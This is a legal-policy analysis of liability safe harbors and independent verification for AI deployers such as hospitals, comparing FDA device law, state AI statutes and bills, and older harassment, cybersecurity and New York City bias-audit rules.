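Hospitals have a different advantage because courts usually treat them as providing a service, not selling devices. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), a patient with a defective Vitek jaw implant sued his surgeon and hospital because Vitek was bankrupt. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to hold them strictly liable, since the implant was incidental to the medical care he had come for. New Hampshire's highest court ruled the same way on an artificial knee in *Royer v. Catholic Medical Center* (1999). This reasoning is convincing for a sealed implant that the hospital neither designed nor altered, but less so for an AI model that the hospital trained on its own records.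 A hospital that sold such a model to other hospitals would look very much like a manufacturer.

A hospital that escapes strict liability still has a duty of care, which it could breach by ignoring a recall notice, for example.

Under the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, a hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. If a hospital's sepsis alarm is legally a device, and the hospital learns that a missed alert may have contributed to an amputation, it must report the injury.

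Hospitals must report injuries that a medical device may have caused. Because hospitals might fear incriminating themselves, Congress generally barred injured patients from using these reports as evidence in a lawsuit, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. Patients can still sue over the injury and prove it in other ways. A duty to report combined with a narrow privilege would suit AI faults well. But it does little to make hospitals look for faults, because the duty starts only when someone at the hospital learns of a possible link between the device and an injury. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

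### How the FDA treats clinical AI

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most were cleared through 510(k), so under *Lohr* their developers have no general immunity.

AI models change more often than the FDA can review them. In 2022 Congress allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes and how the developer will test them. FDA guidance, reissued in August 2025, explains what the plan should contain. The developer of a sepsis alarm might propose to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it catches 80% of cases in every patient group, including dialysis patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Legislators could design a safe harbor the same way and have an outside body approve a hospital's test methods and pass marks in advance.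 The weakness of both arrangements is that the developer or hospital would still decide whether its own system passed.

AI health tools get little monitoring after release. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that developers report results by patient group and describe how they will monitor performance. But Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

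Many clinical tools never reach the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another condition, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations". Congress was relying on the same independent judgment that courts rely on when they let a drug maker warn only the physician. The CITI Program's examples of software that typically qualifies include drug-interaction alerts and prioritized lists of treatment options. The FDA also generally doesn't review software that only writes notes or handles billing.

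On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Its 2022 guidance had counted against software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA will now generally not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

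The FDA also dropped two factors from its analysis of whether software merely supports a professional's decision. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* identifies them as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and the urgency of the decision. Both are obvious problems for a nurse responding to a sepsis alert at night.

The sepsis alarm probably still counts as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* cites examples from the guidance, including software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data, which can escape review, and software that predicts imminent events, which cannot. An alarm that predicts sepsis within hours belongs with the second example. The FDA has authorized at least one AI tool for sepsis (Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024), but hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's model without that authorization.

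When a tool falls outside the definition of a device, device law gives its developer no immunity, and the hospital has no duty under the 1990 Act to report injuries. The hospital's local evaluation may then be the only test of the tool by anyone other than the developer.

### Carrying the precedent over to AI

Supporters of a safe harbor can cite Scalia's point about juries. Suppose a lower alert threshold would have caught the dialysis patient's sepsis but would also have doubled the false alerts, so that nurses ignored more of the real ones. Her jury would hear mostly about the alert that never came. A panel of experts could weigh her loss against the patients whom the higher threshold saved, and a hospital that followed the panel's decision should be able to rely on it. Immunity might also persuade developers and hospitals to pay for a review they would otherwise avoid. And companies sometimes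 respond to liability by leaving the market instead of improving the product, as implant suppliers did.

But hardly any AI deployment has been through a review like that. Congress and the courts have not given immunity even to manufacturers whose devices the FDA checked and cleared, so it would be odd to give it to a hospital that checked its own alarm. The catheter in *Riegel* also had to stay as the FDA had approved it, whereas an AI tool can change with an update, and its accuracy can change when the hospital starts treating different patients. Device law therefore seems to offer no precedent for protecting hospitals that evaluate their own tools. It supports protection only if an independent reviewer has examined the hospital's local results, could have refused permission, and will look again after a significant change. The FDA reviews the developer's product and does none of this for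 individual hospitals, so legislators would have to find or create another reviewer.

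## State laws and bills that reward testing or certification

Colorado and Texas have passed laws that give AI deployers credit for their own testing and risk management, with no outside reviewer. Bills in Ohio and California would instead have state-approved private organizations check AI systems. The Colorado and Texas laws protect deployers only from the state's attorney general, so neither would help a hospital sued by a patient over missed sepsis. Ohio's bill and the first version of California's would help the hospital in that lawsuit.

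### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which became law in May 2024, required deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. High-risk systems are those that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care, provided it had carried out the other duties in the same section and in any rules the attorney general added.

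An employer in Denver that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard. It had to complete an impact assessment for the system and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to tell applicants about the system, explain rejections, and let applicants correct wrong data and appeal.

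The impact assessment had to list any metrics the employer used to evaluate the system's performance, but the employer didn't have to use any. The employer only had to include information it reasonably knew or had available. A contractor could write the assessment, and one assessment could cover several comparable systems. The developer had to supply documents for the assessment, and an employer could probably have completed most of it from those documents.

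Another duty, which came closer to real testing, required the employer to review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination. An employer probably could not do that without comparing, say, the rejection rates of older and younger applicants. The attorney general could also have written rules that made local evaluation a condition of the presumption.

An employer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessments and the annual review if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train the system on its own data, and gave applicants access to the developer's assessment. It could apparently still claim the presumption even if it had not examined anything itself.

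The law also protected testing. Using a system solely to check it for discrimination did not count as discrimination, so the employer could run old applications through a biased model without breaking this law. The law would have affected hospitals less than employers, because it exempted any system that the FDA had approved or cleared.

### Colorado's defense for deployers that found and fixed violations

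Section 6-1-1706 gave deployers a separate affirmative defense if they discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework. They had to discover the violation through feedback they had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), or an internal review. A deployer that chose NIST's framework also had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. The deployer had the burden of proving that it met all these requirements.

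This defense was better designed than the presumption because it covered only violations that the deployer had found, so a test that missed the discrimination gave no protection. Suppose an employer expects to pay $100,000 in penalties for past discrimination that it never finds, after allowing for the chance that there is none and the chance that nobody notices. As in the earlier example, a $10,000 checklist catches 20% of faults, a $60,000 evaluation catches 80%, and fixes are free. With the defense, the employer's total expected cost is $100,000 if it does nothing, $90,000 if it uses the checklist, and $80,000 if it runs the evaluation, so it chooses the evaluation.

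The presumption could have removed this incentive to test. If a program that existed mostly on paper reduced the expected penalty to $40,000, the same three choices would cost $40,000, $42,000 and $68,000, and the employer would do no testing. The annual review was supposed to prevent that, but it would have worked only if the attorney general and the courts insisted on a real one.

Employers also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. An employer that had cured the violation and followed a framework could report it and then rely on the defense, but one that had tested carefully and fixed the problem without ever adopting a framework had to report itself without any defense. This seems backwards, since a framework is only a means of finding and fixing faults, which the second employer had already done.

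The law did not require a deployer to include legally protected information in its notice, so an employer that tested through its lawyers, as Workday did, might have tried to withhold the results.

The presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected applicant could not sue under this law, but she could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim, and the employer could use neither protection against her. The employer also had to keep its assessments and related records for at least three years after it stopped using the system, so her lawyers would have known which documents to request. Documents that the attorney general demanded were exempt from public records requests, but the law did not create a privilege against private plaintiffs.

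These provisions never took effect, so nobody will learn whether Colorado's presumption would have produced testing or paperwork. Legislators postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and repealed the law in May 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty of care, the presumption and the defenses. The section on who bears the loss covers its rules on indemnity and dividing fault.

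### Texas protects deployers that find violations

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not deploy AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, with the sole intent of violating someone's constitutional rights, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. An employer whose software rejects older applicants more often has probably not violated the chapter if nobody intended that result.

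The chapter contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care. An employer in Dallas gets this presumption automatically, while the employer in Denver had to qualify for it. The presumption may not matter much and seems left over from a different kind of statute, because none of the prohibitions on companies depends on reasonable care. The attorney general has to prove intent, and a presumption of reasonable care is little help to a company that discriminated on purpose.

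Under the testing defense, a court cannot hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. This improves on Colorado's version in one respect, because a deployer that runs tests does not also have to comply with a framework.

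But the Texas defense has no cure requirement of its own. If a manager set the software to reject everyone over 50 and the company's compliance staff discovered this in a test, the statute, read literally, would let the company leave the setting alone and still escape liability. A court would probably resist that reading, perhaps by treating each later rejection as a new and knowing violation. Legislators could have prevented this by requiring the defendant to both discover and cure the violation, as Colorado did.

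The example also shows how rarely the defense would apply. The chapter prohibits only intentional conduct, but tests measure a tool's results, so a company can discover a violation by testing only if someone in one department acted intentionally and someone in another found out. Tools much more commonly treat a group badly by accident, and a deployer needs no defense for that in Texas because it does not violate the chapter. A deployer might still value the defense if it worries that continuing to use a tool after a bad test result would look like intent.

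#### The 60-day cure period

The duty to fix violations appears in a different section, on the cure period. The attorney general's notice must name the provisions he believes the company has violated. To avoid a suit, the company must then cure the violation within 60 days and send a written statement that it has done so, has provided documents showing how, and has changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

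A company can use the cure period whether or not it has tested anything, which weakens the reward for testing. Suppose a test costs $20,000. If a violation is curable, an employer that never tested can wait for the attorney general's letter, fix the problem and pay no penalty, so a test would not have reduced what it owes the state. Testing helps only with violations that cannot be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. If the employer has a 5% chance of paying one such penalty, the test saves it at most $10,000 on average. The saving would be much larger if a court counted every rejected applicant as a separate violation.

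A company that fails to cure a curable violation, or breaks a promise made in a cure statement, faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. After a court finds a violation, a state agency that licenses the company can also fine it up to $100,000 or revoke its license if the attorney general recommends doing so.

Apart from those agency sanctions, only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, and it allows no private suits. The attorney general's office must run an online complaint form. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand information including any metrics the company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a high-level description of how the company monitors it. This would be easy to answer for a deployer with good test records, but one with none could truthfully reply that it uses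 no metrics, and the chapter has no penalty for that.

A hospital in Texas has to tell patients when it uses AI in their care. If it forgot, it could use the cure period to correct the violation. If its AI misses sepsis in dialysis patients, that is not a violation unless someone intended it, but an injured patient could still sue for negligence.

### Ohio's bill and the independent verifier

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a government-approved private body that checks AI systems against safety criteria. Fathom, a nonprofit, is the main promoter of the idea. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, competing IVOs verify whether AI systems achieve them, and companies volunteer for verification to gain public trust and "legal clarity". The amount of legal clarity has been the most disputed part.

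The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would offer a great deal of protection. The attorney general would license independent verification organizations. Each applicant would submit a plan that names the risks it wants to check, defines an acceptable level of mitigation for each, and sets measurable targets. The license would cover only the risks for which the attorney general found the plan adequate. Companies would not have to seek verification.

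In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would presume the defendant not liable if a licensed IVO had verified the system at the time and the harm came from a risk the IVO had checked. If the IVO's license covered only one part of the market, the system would have to belong to that part. Deployers could claim the presumption as well as developers. For example, a hospital could claim it for a sepsis alarm after the developer had paid for the verification, even if the hospital had never tested the alarm.

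A patient could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. She would have to prove that the hospital did at least one of the following, and that this caused her injury:

- committed intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- misled the IVO into verifying the system
- broke a commitment it had made to the IVO
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification
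- failed to tell the IVO about newly identified risks, known weaknesses or other required information
- ignored a corrective action that the IVO had prescribed

This list does not include ordinary negligence, so the protection that the bill calls a presumption would work almost like immunity for a negligent hospital.

Three hypothetical hospitals use the same verified alarm. Ashland never tests it and never learns that the alarm misses sepsis in dialysis patients. Bellevue tests it, finds the fault and tells nobody. Canton tests it, reports the fault to the IVO and introduces the manual check that the IVO prescribes. Ashland keeps its protection without paying for a test or a manual check. Bellevue can lose its protection, as it should. Canton keeps the same protection as Ashland but has paid for both the test and the check, and it could lose the protection if its nurses skip the check.

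An IVO could correct this by making local evaluation an express condition of verification, since its plan must include technical and operational requirements for developers or deployers, with continuing monitoring of risks. A patient could then overcome the presumption by proving that Ashland's failure to test caused her injury. But the bill leaves that choice to the IVO, whose client is usually the developer, and the developer may not want its customers burdened with tests. Legislators who want deployers to test would do better to put the condition in the statute.

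According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, a House committee held hearings on the bill on March 3 and 11, 2026, and heard from supporters including a representative of Fathom. In May the House still listed the bill in committee. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year.

### California's SB 813 loses its liability shield

California's SB 813 initially offered stronger protection than Ohio's bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave an affirmative defense to anyone sued over injury or damage from a privately certified AI system, including deployers and end users, unless they had engaged in intentional misconduct.

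The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also predicted that deployers would avoid examining certified systems, because knowing about a danger might help prove that they had caused the harm intentionally. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to Ashland in the Ohio example.

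The Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Chamber of Commerce, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill. The attorneys argued that courts can already give a company credit for meeting good standards and should be free to ignore bad ones. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date.

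The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense, which had also protected deployers, with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers only. The presumption was also much weaker than Ohio's, since a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. It would have changed very little in a negligence suit.

Even the presumption disappeared when McNerney rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a last compromise from July 2026, a clause on how courts should treat audits. Later amendments removed the commission too. The Senate gave its final approval 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

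GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which says that in a suit over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that someone audited the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The text contains no immunity, defense or presumption. Deployers can benefit because the provision covers harm from use. A hospital sued over its sepsis alarm can show the jury such an audit, but the jury can find the audit inadequate.

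The clause probably adds little to existing law, as the Consumer Attorneys' argument implies, but it may settle disputes over whether a jury can hear about an audit. The clause could also help a plaintiff if the auditor had warned the hospital about dialysis patients.

A hospital that wants this modest benefit will have to wait, because the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs. The law defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit could find the hospital's procedures in order without anyone checking how many sepsis cases the alarm misses. An IVO must also have expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing metrics for that assessment, so an audit could include testing the system itself, but the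 law does not require it.

Reactions to the signing were favorable. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office stressed that the framework is voluntary. The trade publication CIO Dive quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the law a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. For now, the two laws help deployers mainly by making it easier to find a competent auditor.

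### Who pays the verifier

Critics of SB 813 doubted that certifiers would be independent. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee shared Haykel's concern that certifiers would compete by being lenient, and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. A coalition of consumer and children's advocates objected that the bill gave private bodies too much discretion and the attorney general too little power over them.

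Fathom replies that its model separates the company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard. Fathom also says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. This answers doubts about Fathom's motives, but not about an IVO that is paid by the companies it checks.

California's final law addresses part of that problem. An IVO can charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO also cannot depend on the company operationally or let the company control its conclusions. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the main pressure on a verifier, which is that a client it fails can hire someone more lenient the next year.

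Ohio's bill would also require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. Applied literally, this would put nearly every IVO out of business. If an IVO verifies 100 systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing such a harm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 87%. The bill lets the attorney general give the IVO a chance to fix the problem when the public interest requires it, and he would presumably do so most of the time. The penalty would also give IVOs a reason to deny that a verified system had caused an injury, even though they are supposed to learn from such cases.

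Changing who pays for evaluations might work better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic for government or pooled funding of evaluators, so that none depends on a single developer. The proposal concerns advanced models, but hospitals could also pool money to have a sepsis alarm tested on several hospitals' records.

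Verifiers also need standards to apply. In a letter quoted in the same analysis, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. These groups have an interest in avoiding mandatory audits, but if they are right, a law like Ohio's would rely on a profession that barely exists to determine who gets near-immunity.

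### A federal bill that protects the verifier

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would make verification compulsory for a few very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The IVO would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response.

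The bill's section on verification gives immunity to the IVO but not to the developer or to companies that deploy the model. Nobody could sue the IVO for losses from a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its obligations under the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since auditors might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems, but this is close to the blanket immunity that Brundage and colleagues rejected.

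The licensing rules are more demanding. An IVO would lose its license if the models it verified failed to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. This rule is a good model for a deployer safe harbor, although the bill does not use it that way. Under a similar rule, a hospital would keep its protection after a missed sepsis case only if it had found the alarm's weakness with dialysis patients, told the developer and done its own part to correct it, so Ashland would not qualify.

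Like the RISE Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Other states

Other legislatures are experimenting on a smaller scale. Virginia has a study of independent verification, and Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot program. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the California legislature that companies could face several incompatible versions of best practice. That would burden a hospital chain operating in multiple states, though less so while verification is voluntary.

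Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers that publish safety reports, an approach that resembles the RISE Act's, but it would not protect deployers. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo annual independent audits. Utah's SB 292 of 2026 contains a defense for automated driving. A defense for one technology is easier to write well than one for all of AI, because legislators can describe the tests they expect.

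### The protections compared

The table covers the measures for deployers and verifiers whose conditions this section has described in detail.

| Measure | Who is protected | From whom | For doing what | Must a fault be fixed? | What forfeits protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, presumption (repealed) | Deployers and developers | Attorney general | Carrying out the duties in the law | No separate cure condition | Missing a duty, or proof of carelessness |
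| Colorado SB 24-205, defense (repealed) | Deployers, developers and others | Attorney general | Finding a violation and following a framework | Yes | Failing to cure, or not following a framework |
| Texas chapter 552, testing defense | Anyone the attorney general sues | Attorney general | Finding a violation through testing or another listed method | No | Nothing stated |
| Texas chapter 552, cure period | Anyone the attorney general notifies | Attorney general | Curing within 60 days and documenting it | Yes | Missing the deadline |
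| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Any defendant, including deployers | People who sue over injury or property damage | Having a system that an IVO has verified | Only if the IVO prescribes it | Recklessness, deceiving the IVO, hiding risks, or ignoring its conditions or corrections, if this caused the injury |
| California SB 813 (in effect January 2027) | Nobody has a presumption or defense, but any party can cite an audit | People who sue over harm | Having an audit | No | Not applicable |
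| FRONTIER Act (bill) | IVOs | People who sue over a catastrophe | Assessing a model under a federal license | No, the IVO only recommends corrections | Willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

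## Evidence from harassment, cybersecurity and hiring-audit rules

Colorado repealed its AI law before it took effect and the Texas law is less than a year old, so it is too early to see how AI deployers respond to a safe harbor. Older rules have had more time to work. Federal courts protect some employers that took reasonable care to prevent sexual harassment, several states protect companies with recognized cybersecurity programs, and New York City requires audits of hiring software but offers no protection for doing them. Such rules can lead organizations to produce more documents, test more, or do less harm. Researchers can count documents fairly easily but usually have to infer the effects on testing and harm.

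### Harassment policies as a defense

In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about supervisors who had harassed women at work, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It held that an employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile workplace, but it gave employers an affirmative defense. The employer has to prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way. The defense is unavailable if the harassment led to a firing, a demotion or a similar penalty.

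Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard in Boca Raton, Florida. The city had a written policy against harassment but never gave it to the lifeguards, and it did not track how their supervisors behaved, so the Court ruled that it could not claim the defense. By the same logic, a hospital whose sepsis evaluation never reached the nurses would have trouble proving reasonable care.

The requirement about the employee does not carry over to AI. Faragher knew that someone was harassing her, but a patient who doesn't know that an AI failed to raise an alert cannot complain about it. A similar defense for hospitals would depend entirely on the hospital's conduct, so it would matter more that somebody examines that conduct closely.

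Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* that complaint procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, first inside organizations and then in court. Krieger, Best and Edelman tested the consequences in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), using a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of such policies as evidence of fairness without looking at how they worked.

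Written opinions leave out cases that settled, and employers with policies may also have discriminated less. But nearly all of these opinions came before the 1998 rulings or very soon after, so judges were already giving employers credit for paperwork without a formal safe harbor. This is a problem for opponents of safe harbors who trust courts to tell good testing from bad under ordinary negligence law, because a judge who is impressed by a harassment policy may be just as impressed by the minutes of an AI committee.

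#### Which programs helped

The defense also cannot explain most companies' harassment procedures and training. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that 95% of companies had complaint procedures and 74% had training by 1998. In *Harvard Business Review*, Dobbin and Kalev (2020) recall that these programs had seemed like good news for both employees and companies.

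Surveys of federal workers were less encouraging. Training and complaint procedures hardly existed in 1980. By 1987 three-quarters of workers had completed training, and by 1994 four-fifths knew how to file a complaint. The share of women who reported harassment in the previous two years was 42% in 1980, 42% in 1987 and 44% in 1994.

Dobbin and Kalev looked for effects at 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. A good program may increase the number of harassment complaints, so they measured the share of women in management instead, reasoning that harassment often makes women quit. They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, and controlled for its other personnel policies and trends in its state and industry.

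| Program | Where women held the fewest management jobs | Where women held the most management jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian American women managers | More Hispanic women managers, possibly fewer white women |
| Training for managers | 16% more white women managers | 14% to 16% more Black, Hispanic and Asian American women managers |
| Training for all employees | No gain | Fewer white women managers |

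The percentages are relative. If white women held 5% of the management jobs at a workplace, a 16% increase would bring them to 5.8%.

The complaint procedure, the program closest to the terms of the legal defense, did worst. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey in which 66% of federal workers who complained faced retaliation. Manager training, which taught managers to notice harassment and step in, did best. Employee training mostly listed forbidden behavior. Adding manager training to a complaint procedure did not make the procedure work better. In a hospital, the equivalent of manager training would be teaching ward managers to recognize cases the alarm missed, rather than giving nurses a form for reporting them.

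Employers chose when to adopt these programs, and some may have set up a complaint procedure because women were already leaving. The number of women in management also depends on much besides harassment. Dobbin and Kalev tested whether manager training was only a sign that the employer favored equality. If it was, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, and it did not. The study shows that some documented care was useless or harmful, but because it compared programs rather than legal rules, it cannot show whether the defense raised or lowered harassment.

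### Cybersecurity programs

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is much closer in form to the safe harbors proposed for AI. It gives a company that suffers a data breach an affirmative defense against tort claims that it failed to have reasonable security. The company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO 27000 standards and the controls of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. The program's scale should suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its program.

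By its own terms, the statute is meant as an incentive and is not intended to set a minimum standard. A company without a program does not violate the statute, but it cannot use the defense. Other states have followed with different rewards and conditions.

| State and year | What the company gains | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | A defense that also covers its response to the breach and its notices to customers | Follow a recognized framework, and act in reasonable time on threats it knows about |
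| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Follow a recognized framework, and avoid gross negligence |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defense like Ohio's | Follow a recognized framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions | Avoid gross negligence and willful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Meet requirements that rise with the number of employees |

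Utah's law addresses companies' fear of testing. A company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act on it in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. But under the statute a risk assessment does not count as actual notice, so a company does not lose the defense just because an assessment finds a weakness. The drawback is that a company could leave a serious weakness it found this way unfixed for a year and still claim the defense, unless a court decided that its program no longer conformed to the framework.

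Iowa's statute treats a cybersecurity program's scale as appropriate if the program costs at least as much to run as the greatest loss the company could reasonably expect from a breach. That makes little economic sense, since nobody should spend $1 million to avoid a $1 million loss that may never happen. It also rewards spending instead of results. Tennessee's law requires no program, so it cannot encourage testing or paperwork.

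The amount of testing these laws require depends on the framework. The payment card industry's security standard, which companies in Ohio can use in combination with another framework, requires regular scans and an annual penetration test, in which testers try to break into the company's systems. In Texas, a business with 50 employees only has to follow the most basic group of CIS controls, which does not include a penetration test. But these basic controls are specific actions, such as listing devices and installing updates, so they are more concrete than NIST's AI framework.

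The effect of these laws on breaches is hard to isolate. A company that operates nationally usually runs one security program, so Ohio's law may influence its offices in Indiana, which makes a comparison between the two states unreliable. Companies also keep their programs private. Breach counts include only detected breaches, so a law that made companies monitor their networks better could seem to cause more breaches. When a lawsuit settles, no judge rules on whether the company's program was adequate.

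Many state laws that require companies to notify people of a data breach include a kind of safe harbor, an exception for encrypted data. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no sign that encryption software reduced publicized data losses at hospitals. Losses from internal fraud and missing computers went up. Hospitals that expected trouble may have been quicker to buy the software, so encryption did not necessarily cause the increase. But a hospital could adopt a recognized safeguard and qualify for the exception without getting better at protecting its records.

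Companies generally have to tell people when a breach exposes their data, so many victims find out that something went wrong. Patients get no similar notice when a clinical AI alarm misses their sepsis. This difference favors the older cybersecurity rule.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

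For each race and sex, the audit reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this threshold is only a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to fix a tool with low ratios. It also does not protect the employer from discrimination suits.

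#### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human conclusion. When two employers use identical software, the law can cover one and not the other, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

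In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants through this search and a follow-up survey. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

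An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit on its website has no automated hiring tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The 95% figure therefore does not measure how many employers broke the law. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

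Several auditors said that some clients paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Their lawyers may well have advised this. Fines for one violation every day for a year would total at most $547,500, and if the chance of having to pay that is 2%, the expected fine is about $11,000. A published ratio of 0.7 could cost far more in a discrimination suit. The law therefore led to more testing than was made public, and the results that applicants could not see were probably the worst ones.

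#### What the audits contained

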